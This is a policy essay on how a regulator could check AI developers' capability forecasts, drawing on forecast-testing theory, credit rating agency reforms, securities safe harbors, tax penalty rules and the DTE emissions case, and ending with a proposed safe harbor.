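A single miss, even a 21-fold one, doesn't show that a developer is biased. Suppose that honest forecasts of a test score have errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that a developer takes 4 points off each one. The regulator wants at most a 5% risk of accusing an honest developer and an 80% chance of catching this one. It needs about

((1.645 + 0.842) × 8 / 4)² ≈ 25

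independent forecasts. The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the developer takes off 8 points, 7 forecasts are enough, and if it takes off 12, only 3 are. A record can therefore expose gross understatement fairly soon, but a developer that needs only a few points to get under a threshold is much safer.

A developer that releases one flagship model a year would take 25 years to accumulate 25 forecasts. Developers release models more often than that, and the OpenAI study covers four GPT-5 releases in about seven months. But releases built on the same pre-trained model share any error in the forecast for that model.

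Forecasting several benchmarks for each model helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. If the training data turns out better than planned, the model will probably beat most of its forecasts together. With *m* benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, one model is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, so the regulator would still need 14 models. Even a thousand benchmarks would be worth only 2.

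The errors in OpenAI's 20 categories are not independent. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to one cause, differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one was correct to the first decimal place. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time, so this split would be weak evidence of bias even if the errors were independent.

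A regulator could get more data by pooling developers. Five companies releasing one flagship model a year each would produce 25 forecasts in five years, enough to detect a 4-point bias across the industry but not to identify who was responsible. If the regulator instead tested each company separately, with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of falsely accusing at least one would be 23% if all five were honest. Even a real bias may be unintentional, since standard forecasting methods tend to leave out post-training. A developer whose forecasts are consistently lower than its competitors', relative to the results, deserves more suspicion than one that shares the industry's error.

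### Passing the test without being honest

A regulator can check probability forecasts for calibration. About 20% of the models that a developer gave a 20% chance of crossing a threshold should cross it. A developer that declares 19% when it believes 40% will eventually fail this check, but the regulator would need about 30 models to catch it with the same error rates as before.

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that anyone with a random device can produce forecasts that end up calibrated whatever happens. One way is to track how accurate each figure has been. If forecasts of 30% have been too low and forecasts of 40% too high, the forecaster picks randomly between the two. Depending on the pick, the outcome either improves one figure's record or worsens the other's,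 and with the right odds the errors shrink over time.

AI developers aren't ignorant, and they make too few forecasts to use this trick. A bigger worry is a developer that knows a lot and reveals only some of it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) examines how much an informed expert can withhold and still pass a calibration test. Suppose that half of a developer's models have a 10% chance of crossing the capability threshold and half have a 28% chance, and that precautions apply from 20%. Honest forecasts would trigger precautions for half the models. If the developer declares 19% for all of them, it never has to take precautions, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated because 19% of its models do cross. Under the quadratic rule, its average penalty would be only about 6% higher than if it were honest, which is hardly a deterrent.

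Calibration does limit the trick. If 40% of the developer's models cross, it can't pass by declaring 19% every time.

Some tests can screen out ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) found in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that these tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. An AI regulator could ask what the model would score if it got twice the reinforcement learning, or if a half-finished training method worked. Better still, the developer could file the formula that produced its forecast, so that the regulator could apply it to whatever the developer ends up building.

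Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, found that testing also generally becomes possible if the tester accepts that a true expert will occasionally fail. A regulator can accept that more easily if failing leads to an inquiry than if it leads straight to a fine.

### Comparing rival forecasters

Testing two forecasters against each other is easier than testing one alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can always identify which one, within a fixed time and to any desired precision.

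Forecasters can be compared by the probability each gave to the actual outcomes. Suppose the developer gives every model a 19% chance of crossing a capability threshold and an outside team gives 40%. Each model that crosses favors the outside team by 40 to 19, and each that stays below favors the developer by 81 to 60. If 4 of 10 models cross, the record favors the outside team by only about 3 to 1. If 12 of 30 cross, it favors them by 34 to 1. The comparison still takes years, but the regulator doesn't need to know the correct probability to make it.

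A second forecaster also exposes the developer that forecasts 19% for every model. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking whether each forecaster is calibrated given the others' forecasts. If an outside team can tell models with a 10% chance of crossing the threshold from those with a 28% chance, the regulator can look only at the models the team rated at 28% and see that 28% of them crossed, although the developer had forecast 19%.

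This works only if the outside team has access to the developer's data. The regulator should also not give a prize to the most accurate forecaster. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites research showing that forecasters competing for such a prize have a reason to misreport what they believe. Paying each team separately under a proper scoring rule avoids the problem.

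A long series of forecasts can also make a forecaster look better than he is. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider an employer deciding whether to hire a forecaster after seeing a series of his reports. If the employer could see the forecaster's actual information, he could reward consistency, because good information tends to point the same way. But even a forecaster with bad information can report consistently. The best fixed rule is to pick one date in advance and hire the forecaster if his prediction from that date comes true. The date shouldn't be too late, because by then bad forecasters know the answer too.

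For AI, this supports scoring the forecast made before training and giving no credit for later revisions, whether they agree with it or get closer to the result. However, the forecaster in this model only wants to be hired, whereas a developer also saves money by predicting low. Reputation doesn't guarantee honesty even among people who forecast for a living, since *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) found evidence that strategic incentives bias surveys of professional forecasters.

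### Secrets, races and vague forecasts

Developers can reasonably object that a forecast gives away their plans. Belfield accepts that expected capability may be commercially sensitive, and that rivals who learn a developer's training schedule might change their own to beat it. A published forecast of a big jump could also speed up the race that safety rules are meant to slow. Sealing the forecast until the model's release avoids most of these problems, because by then rivals can test the model themselves. The forecasting method may stay valuable for longer, so the developer could give the method to the regulator and publish only the forecast number.

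Sealing has two drawbacks, though. It lets a developer with a low forecast wait until release to explain it to investors who expect a strong model. It also gives the public no warning, and Belfield wants schools, job centers and others to have time to prepare. A possible compromise is to publish a broad range, such as "30 to 50 tasks", and seal the exact figure.

Some developers would try to satisfy a publication rule with a forecast too vague to be wrong, such as "a meaningful improvement in cyber capability". The regulator can prevent this by writing the question itself and asking the developer only for a number. American intelligence agencies used this approach in a public forecasting tournament that began in 2011. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* quotes one of its questions: "Will North Korea launch a multi-stage missile before May 10th, 2014?" A company's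 own danger levels are a poor basis for a question, because the company can redefine them before anyone scores the forecast.

### Can American law compel a forecast?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI is testing those limits by challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that xAI's argument that the summary would reveal trade secrets was too general to persuade him. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

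The free-speech question is more serious for forecasts. The judge applied an intermediate level of scrutiny, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which is much harder for a law to survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that even the judge who ruled against xAI saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.

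A victory for California wouldn't settle whether a state can demand forecasts. According to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*, a brief supporting AB 2013 relies on a doctrine that lets governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about products, and stresses that the law doesn't require anyone to give opinions. A company's forecast that its next model will solve 40 hacking tasks is an opinion, and possibly a controversial one, whereas what data it used is a matter of fact.

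A confidential filing might be easier to defend than a published one. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government, and treated AB 2013 as making companies address the public. A law could also demand only facts, such as the results of small training runs and copies of any forecasts the company has already made. If a company's researchers predicted 60 tasks, it is a fact that they did. But requiring companies to hand over their forecasts gives them a reason not to write them down.

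The state could avoid much of the problem by making the forecast optional, as the European Union and the April version of SB 1047 did, and requiring any developer that files one to agree to its later publication.

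## What happened when credit rating agencies had to publish their record?

Credit rating agencies forecast whether borrowers will repay their debts, and since 2007 American law has required officially recognized agencies to publish how those forecasts turned out. It is hard to show that publication improved the forecasts. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also made the agencies easier to sue, which had clearer effects, though not the ones Congress wanted. The agencies refused to let borrowers quote their ratings in documents that investors could sue over, and they may have started rating some companies too low.

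### Ratings as forecasts

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will default, or fail to pay what it owes. The agency S&P uses grades from AAA down to D, which marks a default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade".

Regulators spent decades building rules on these grades. A rule might limit a fund to investment-grade bonds, or require an insurer to hold more capital against speculative ones. One step in grade could therefore determine who was allowed to buy a bond, much as the result of one hacking task could determine whether a developer needs a hardened data center. Since the 1970s, the borrower has usually paid for the rating. An agency that grades harshly may lose the customer to a rival, so agencies, like AI developers, have a reason to understate risk.

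### Thousands of ratings, one mistake

The agencies failed worst on mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the payments. Investors in the top slice were paid first, so an agency could rate that slice AAA even if many of the loans were risky, as long as not too many homeowners defaulted at once.

Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States had that rating. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The commission called the three largest agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", as quoted in a press release by Egan-Jones (2026), a smaller rival.

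A security can be downgraded without defaulting, though. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA mortgage securities without government backing had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is a large loss for a grade meant to signal almost no risk, but much milder than the 83% downgrade rate suggests. How badly the ratings failed depends on the measure, and the agencies control the downgrade rate because they decide when to downgrade.

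Many of the ratings failed together because they assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once. The agencies had a long published record on company bonds, though Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* points out that they kept Enron and WorldCom at investment grade until shortly before both went bankrupt. Even a perfect record on company bonds would have been poor evidence that the agencies could rate a new kind of security. Likewise, an AI developer that has forecast programming scores well for years has not shown that it can forecast how much its next model will help someone design a biological weapon.

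### How to read a default table

Since 2006, a rating agency that wants official recognition from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has had to supply statistics on how its ratings performed over short, medium and long periods. This requirement is now in the U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*. Congress added to it in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. Under SEC rules completed in 2014, agencies publish their results over one, three and ten years in a common format. They also publish the history of individual ratings so that outsiders can do their own calculations, with a delay of up to a year for ratings the borrower paid for.

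A ten-year table for company bonds might look like this, with invented figures:

| Rating ten years ago | Number of ratings | Still rated | Defaulted | Paid off | Withdrawn for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 50 | 58% | 0% | 30% | 12% |
| BBB | 800 | 45% | 4% | 33% | 18% |
| BB | 500 | 27% | 12% | 36% | 25% |
| B | 600 | 12% | 25% | 33% | 30% |

Each row follows one group of ratings over the ten years. The default percentages should rise as the grades fall, and here they do, so this agency is good at ranking borrowers. It is harder to judge whether 4% is too many defaults for BBB, because agencies generally don't promise that a grade stands for a fixed probability. An AI developer that files a numerical forecast gives the public more to check.

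The last column shows that the agency withdrew 144 of its 800 BBB ratings. If it withdrew them because the borrowers were in trouble, and a third of those borrowers later defaulted, the true default rate would be 10% instead of 4%. A developer that never opened its worst sealed forecasts would make its record look better in the same way.

A ten-year table also requires ten years of data, so a reader in 2006 couldn't have consulted one for the newest mortgage securities, which hadn't existed that long.

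Europe collects much of this information centrally. The EU's securities regulator runs a database of performance statistics and, since 2016, has run a free website where anyone can look up agencies' ratings. If every agency has to send its data to one place in one format, outsiders can compare agencies more easily and the regulator is more likely to notice gaps.

### Who checks the record?

The published rating histories sometimes have gaps. In their annual report on the agencies, SEC staff (2025) describe a large agency that left out a significant number of ratings for several years and a small agency that left out numerous ratings for two months. The staff had also found incomplete histories at a large agency the year before, and were still reviewing whether its new procedures worked.

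The SEC can examine whether an agency follows its own methods, but the law forbids it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Its staff therefore leave users to judge whether the ratings are any good. Congress gave the SEC power to suspend an agency's recognition for a class of securities if its ratings prove inaccurate, but it is hard to see how the SEC could use that power confidently without judging ratings.

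The SEC can act more easily on false information. In August 2026 it refused to recognize Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities, both of which it had previously recognized. *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC found inaccurate information in the application about the company's work on asset-backed securities, so it didn't have to decide whether the company's forecasts were any good. An AI regulator could similarly reject a filing that left out small training runs.

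### Taking ratings out of the rules

Dodd-Frank also told federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) reports that the SEC's changes took effect in 2011 and a leading bank regulator's in 2013. If no rule depends on a rating, a borrower has less reason to shop for a flattering one. To copy this reform, an AI regulator would have to stop using forecasts to trigger its rules and go back to something like compute.

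State insurance regulators kept using ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold. Insurers have since increasingly used private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower or chosen investors. The SEC staff report that small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. When the insurance regulators' national association compared private ratings with its own office's assessments, the smaller agencies' grades were notably higher on average, according to a press article in a consultation response published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound". The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (June 2026) reported on research with a similar conclusion, that ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit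 market systematically understate risk.

These findings suggest that inflated ratings are a bigger problem where a rule still depends on the grade and the public can't see the grade. A confidential capability forecast that decides a developer's duties would have both features. In 2024 the insurance regulators adopted a procedure that lets their own analysts replace a rating they consider unreasonable, but they haven't demanded publication. The procedure is close to having an AI regulator check a developer's forecast against its own.

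### The refusal to be quoted

The last of the reforms made agencies easier to sue. When sued, they had usually argued that ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects unless the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Dodd-Frank let investors bring a fraud case by showing that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security it rated. It also denied agencies the protection that securities law gives to forecasts.

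In a change that went further, Dodd-Frank abolished an SEC rule that had exempted recognized rating agencies from liability as experts. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over material errors in a registration statement, which a company files when it sells securities to the public. Investors can sue any expert whose work the statement quotes with the expert's consent, and they don't have to prove that the expert lied. The expert has to show that it investigated reasonably. Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that, after the exemption ended, a seller of asset-backed securities needed an agency's consent to include its rating, and an agency that consented became liable as an expert.

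In the week before the change took effect, the major agencies announced that they wouldn't let registration statements include their ratings. Another SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed securities, such as bundles of car loans, to disclose the rating in the prospectus if the sale depended on getting one. Hamilton (2011), drawing on an account by the attorney general of Massachusetts, reports that the public market for these securities froze on 22 July 2010 because sellers had to disclose ratings that the agencies wouldn't let them use.

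Ford's finance company had reportedly already pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The SEC announced the same day that sellers could leave ratings out for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*), and Ford went ahead with the sale. In November the SEC extended this relief "pending further notice". It told Ford in a letter, *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), that the agencies were still unwilling to consent and that, without the extension, nobody could sell asset-backed securities in registered offerings.

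The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining Congress, which had wanted rating agencies to owe investors a duty of competence. More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and others were still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief.

The agencies kept rating these securities, and investors could still look up the ratings elsewhere. The only ratings that disappeared were the ones investors could have sued over under Section 11. The agencies refused consent for company bonds too, but the SEC didn't need to intervene there because companies could leave the ratings out of their filings.

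An AI developer would have less power than the rating agencies to make a regulator back down by refusing to cooperate. The agencies won because their refusal stopped other companies from raising money. Under a law that imposes full precautions on any developer that doesn't file a forecast, a developer that refuses to file mainly hurts itself. But the law could give outside teams the same power the agencies had if it required one to sign off on the forecast before training and made that team liable for errors. If every qualified team refused to sign, training would stop across the industry, and the regulator would probably give way as the SEC did.

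### Did heavier liability improve ratings?

Dimitrov and his coauthors studied more than 26,000 rating announcements for US corporate bonds between 2006 and May 2012. The average rating rose from about BB+ to BBB− after Dodd-Frank, as the economy recovered. But after the researchers adjusted for differences in companies' debts, profits and other characteristics, ratings were lower than before Dodd-Frank, and the odds that a bond would get a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high.

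They also found that the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times as high. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted every speculative-grade bond that didn't default within a year as a false warning. In the invented table, only 12% of BB bonds default within ten years, so the great majority survive any single year even if the agency rated them perfectly. The count therefore depends largely on how many bonds agencies put in the speculative grades. The researchers also tried two years instead of one, but that doesn't change this much.

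Before Dodd-Frank, a bond's price fell by 1.02% on average when an agency downgraded it, and afterwards by 0.65%. Investors apparently found downgrades less informative. Dimitrov and his coauthors argue that agencies had begun to downgrade companies to protect themselves. The law gives an agency more reason to fear rating a borrower too high than too low, because nobody sues over a speculative grade for a company that stays solvent.

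The earlier period includes the 2008 crisis, when bad news might have moved prices more anyway. The researchers address this best by comparing industries. Moody's and S&P had more to lose from a damaged reputation in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had little business. The average price drop in those industries shrank from 1.49% to 0.40%, while it didn't change significantly elsewhere. The researchers found no similar pattern in stock prices after the 2001 recession.

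Other researchers have reached different results.

- Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that rating changes became more informative after Dodd-Frank, except for highly complex assets.
- *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades.

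The evidence therefore does not show that liability made ratings worse in general. The exception for complex assets is the most discouraging result for AI, because a frontier model is far more like a complex security than like a state government's bond.

None of this research isolates the effect of publishing a record. Dimitrov and his coauthors' data end before the SEC finished its rules on published histories, so their study mainly measured the response to the threat of lawsuits and penalties.

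### When agencies compete

Competition between agencies hasn't reliably improved ratings either. As Dimitrov and colleagues recount, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings fell as Fitch won more business. A good reputation earns an agency future profit, but a strong rival reduces that profit, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. A borrower that dislikes its grade can also go to another agency.

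*Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) found that after Dodd-Frank, companies became less likely to ask for a third rating, usually from Fitch, and that those third ratings moved markets less. The three largest agencies still had 94% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 99% in 2007.

The problem is more that sellers choose which agency rates their products than that agencies compete. Dodd-Frank ordered a study of a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to mortgage securities and similar products instead of letting sellers choose. The SEC completed the study in 2012 but had not set up such a system by April 2014. If AI developers could likewise choose their outside forecasters, adding more teams might make the forecasts worse.

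### The settlements

The largest payments came from traditional fraud claims, not from the new liability rules. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million in a similar case, and neither company admitted breaking the law.

The government accused S&P of promising investors objective, independent ratings while letting its desire for business influence them, so it didn't have to argue that a wrong rating was itself illegal. It relied heavily on internal messages, including one from 2007 in which an S&P analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A case against an AI developer might similarly rest on internal memos. Even with such evidence, S&P didn't pay until roughly eight years after the worst ratings, and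 an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

### Differences between agencies and developers

Recognized agencies had more than 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, according to the SEC's staff. Even a small bias can show up across that many ratings. An AI developer forecasts the capabilities of only a few models, so it could hide a bias for years.

Agencies also rate companies they don't run, although they can ask questions when they doubt a borrower's figures. A developer builds the model it is forecasting, so it has much better information and fewer excuses for ignoring it. It can also make the forecast come true by changing the model or the effort it puts into testing.

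The biggest difference between rating agencies and AI developers is who bears the losses from excessive caution. An agency that rates a company too low loses little, but the company may have to borrow less. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the reform, compared with similar companies that had no rating. A developer that overestimates its model's capabilities has to pay for the extra $50 million of precautions itself. Heavy penalties are therefore less likely to cause excessive caution in developers than they were in agencies, though an outside forecaster who doesn't pay for the precautions would respond much as the agencies did.

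## Which wrong forecasts should be excused?

A regulator shouldn't fine a developer for a forecast that turns out too low if the developer used a sound method, kept its records and reported the error promptly. The developer should still have to take the precautions that an accurate forecast would have triggered. Other areas of law excuse forecasters who didn't know they were wrong, who had reasonable grounds, or who followed an approved method. A developer could exploit any of these tests if it were the only one a law used.

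### Knowledge, grounds and method

| Test | What has to be proved | Who usually has to prove it | How a developer can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer knew its forecast was false | The regulator or whoever sues | Avoid making an internal estimate |
| Reasonable basis | The developer lacked the grounds that such a forecast needs | The regulator or whoever sues, though some laws make the forecaster prove it had grounds | Hire an expert who will support a low figure |
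| Approved method | The developer followed a published procedure | The developer | Follow the procedure to the letter where it plainly doesn't fit |

Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will solve 40 hacking tasks, and the model solves 58. The developer had trained a few small models but never asked its post-training team what they were planning. It passes the knowledge test, because nobody who approved the forecast expected a higher figure. It probably fails the reasonable-basis test, because asking would have been easy. Whether it passes the approved-method test depends on whether the procedure required forecasters to account for post-training.

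### How US law shelters company forecasts

Since 1995, American securities law has protected public companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts. Under *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, investors who sue over a "forward-looking statement" lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. If a company made the statement, they have to prove that an executive who made or approved it knew. They also lose if the company labeled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ from the forecast.

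A company needs to meet only one of these conditions, so warnings might protect even a forecast it knew was false. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, a law article, argues that they do. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes two early appeals rulings, issued a month apart in 1999. One protected a company because the investors hadn't specifically alleged that its spokesperson knew the statements were false. The other protected a company because it had given sufficient warnings.

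If an AI law copied this structure, a developer whose researchers expected a model to complete 60 tasks could file a forecast of 40, attach a page of warnings about post-training, and claim protection. A safe harbor for capability forecasts should therefore require honesty in every case.

The shelter's exclusions are more useful to copy. It doesn't cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, probably because investors have little public record of the company to check. It also excludes companies that a court or agency has found in the past three years to have violated the antifraud rules. An AI law could likewise withhold protection from a developer's first frontier model and from any developer that recently filed a false forecast. The shelter applies only to private lawsuits, so the government can still sue.

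Companies going public still have a reason to include warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that every federal circuit has some form of the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which judges can find that a forecast was not misleading because it came with adequate warnings.

Congress hoped that the shelter would encourage companies to publish more forecasts. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC observed that companies had not used it to publish more or better forecasts. One explanation was that courts had so far given little guidance on how it worked. This evidence is early, but it suggests that protection alone may not persuade AI developers to publish forecasts they would otherwise keep private.

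### When is an opinion misleading?

A capability forecast is an opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed when a company is liable for its opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy services provider for nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then sued under Section 11, the law that led rating agencies to refuse to be quoted.

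The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can mislead investors by leaving out facts about how it formed the opinion. If it writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will expect that it made a meaningful legal inquiry first. It may be liable if it made no such inquiry or if its lawyers told it the opposite. It doesn't have to mention every doubt, though. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer objects, the company can usually leave out the objection. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

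By the same reasoning, a developer could fairly file a forecast of 40 tasks if six of its senior researchers predicted about 40 and a junior colleague predicted 58, but not if it had done no experiments. The justices also noted that people expect more work behind a precise opinion. A chief executive who believes she has 1.3 million televisions in a warehouse has presumably checked more carefully than one who believes she has enough to meet demand. Similarly, a forecast of 40 tasks implies more research than a forecast of "modest improvement".

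An investor has to identify particular facts that the company left out, which the Court called "no small task". A regulator that could demand the developer's records would find this easier. A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. That protection makes sense when investors can decline to buy the shares, but the people exposed to a stolen model can't decline the risk. A developer that admits its forecast is a guess hasn't misled the regulator, but it hasn't given the regulator a reason to lift an expensive duty either.

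Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with only part of the ruling, objected that someone relying on an expert also relies on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough. He warned that the majority's approach would let anyone harmed by a wrong opinion claim that the speaker should have investigated more. His objection is stronger for capability forecasts than for legal opinions, because forecasters have no settled professional standard. A developer may have no way to know, for instance, how many combinations of training settings a judge would expect it to try.

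A reasonable-basis test also encourages a developer to shop for a favorable estimate. The developer could ask five outside teams for estimates, file the lowest, and cite that team's credentials if the forecast proves wrong. A law can make this harder by requiring the developer to disclose every estimate it commissioned. California's SB 53 already uses a form of the reasonable-basis test for statements about catastrophic risk.

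### Penalty protection in tax law

American tax law relies more on approved methods. A multinational company can shift profits to a low-tax country through the price one subsidiary charges another. "Transfer pricing" rules require the price that two independent companies would have agreed on. Since no such sale took place, the company has to estimate that price, and like an AI developer, it saves money by estimating in its own favor.

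If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later makes a large enough correction, the company owes the missing tax plus a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% for the largest corrections. Section 6662 of the tax code waives the penalty if the company reasonably chose and applied a method from the regulations. To qualify, the company must have had documents explaining its choice when it filed its return, and it must hand them over within 30 days of a request.

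Suppose the IRS adds $10 million to the company's taxable income and the tax rate is 21%. The company owes $2.1 million in tax, plus interest, even if its documents are perfect. Without adequate documents, it also owes a $420,000 penalty.

The deadline prevents a company from inventing a justification after an audit begins. A company may also use an unlisted method if it shows that the listed ones were unlikely to give a reliable answer, so officials don't have to foresee every kind of transaction. A company that wants more certainty can negotiate an advance agreement with the IRS on which method to use, subject to stated assumptions.

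A company can still exploit the rule by picking comparison companies that support the price it wants and documenting the choice at length. An AI developer could do the same with its choice of scaling curve. The IRS can argue that the company didn't apply its method reasonably, so even an approved-method test partly depends on judgment.

### Can a regulator challenge a forecast before the result is in?

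This question has come up in air-pollution law. Before overhauling a power plant, an American utility must project whether the work will significantly increase the plant's emissions. If so, the utility needs a permit, which usually means installing expensive pollution controls. The utility can exclude from its projection any emissions that the plant could have produced before the overhaul and that are unrelated to the work, such as those caused by growing demand for electricity.

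In 2010 DTE Energy spent $65 million overhauling part of Michigan's largest coal-fired power plant. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. DTE Energy Company* (2017), a federal appeals ruling, sets out the calculation behind the notice DTE sent to the state the day before work began:

| | Tons per year |
|---|---|
| Increase in nitrogen oxides | 4,096 |
| Increase in sulfur dioxide | 3,701 |
| Total increase | 7,797 |
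| Less demand growth | −7,797 |
| Projected increase for permit purposes | 0 |

An increase of 40 tons in either pollutant would have counted as significant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued, and DTE argued that the case was premature because emissions hadn't risen. In 2013 the appeals court let the case proceed. According to Justia's summary of that decision, *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), the court said utilities could start work without EPA second-guessing their projections, but EPA did not have to wait until after the work to challenge blatant violations. Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, read this as allowing EPA to challenge a projection on narrow procedural grounds but not on its substance. The trial judge took a similar view and ruled for DTE again.

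The appeals court reversed him a second time in 2017. The lead opinion held that EPA could examine whether the facts supported DTE's deduction, and found that DTE had supplied none. Breakdowns had kept the unit out of service almost 20% of the time, and the overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so at least some of the extra pollution seemed to come from the work. When EPA reran DTE's computer model, the results pointed to falling demand.

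Only one judge fully endorsed this reasoning. A second agreed with the outcome because the 2013 decision bound her, and the third dissented. But according to the lead opinion, all three accepted, given that decision, that later emissions did not affect whether the original projection had complied with the rules.

Jaffe (2017), in *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, objected that the regulations don't provide for EPA to review projections before construction, and that emissions never significantly increased. The judge who had joined reluctantly also thought that letting EPA sue so early amounted to requiring its approval. The lead opinion answered that a utility can start construction without waiting for EPA but does so at its own risk. The emissions record is also weaker evidence for DTE than it looks, because soon after EPA sued, the trial court ordered DTE not to run the unit more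 than it had before the overhaul. Nobody can tell what the emissions would have been without that order.

In December 2017, EPA's head changed how the agency reviewed companies' projections in a memo, *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (Pruitt, 2017). EPA would now challenge projections only for "clear error" or when companies skipped required procedures, according to E&E News' *Pruitt backs off enforcement of power plant program*. Four days after the memo, the Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal, according to Utility Dive. NRDC's *Trump EPA Abdicates Law Enforcement, Gives Polluters Amnesty* argued that the policy limited EPA to the cursory review that the appeals court had rejected. EPA later withdrew the memo in its *Memorandum rescinding in its entirety the December 7, 2017, memorandum*. An AI law should spell out the regulator's power to challenge forecasts,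 so that that power doesn't depend on who runs the agency.

The case for early challenges is stronger for AI than for power plants. A utility can install pollution controls later and stop further excess emissions, but adding security later can't undo months of exposure to theft. An AI developer could also make the kind of deduction DTE made. It might calculate that its model will solve 58 tasks, subtract 18 for "improvements unrelated to this training run", and declare 40. A regulator should be able to reject that deduction when the developer files it. Under the principle in the DTE case, the filing would break the rules even if the model later solved only 35 tasks.

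### A safe harbor for capability forecasts

A safe harbor could borrow from all of these laws. To avoid a fine for a wrong forecast, a developer would have to meet all of the following conditions.

- **Small-scale runs.** Before filing, it trains as many small models as the approved method requires and submits all the results, including curves it decided not to use.
- **Post-training plans.** It discloses the techniques it is using or testing and allows for them in the forecast. If it later uses one that it was already developing but left out, it loses protection.
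- **A range.** It files a range whose width comes from the method's past errors, so it can't choose a convenient width.
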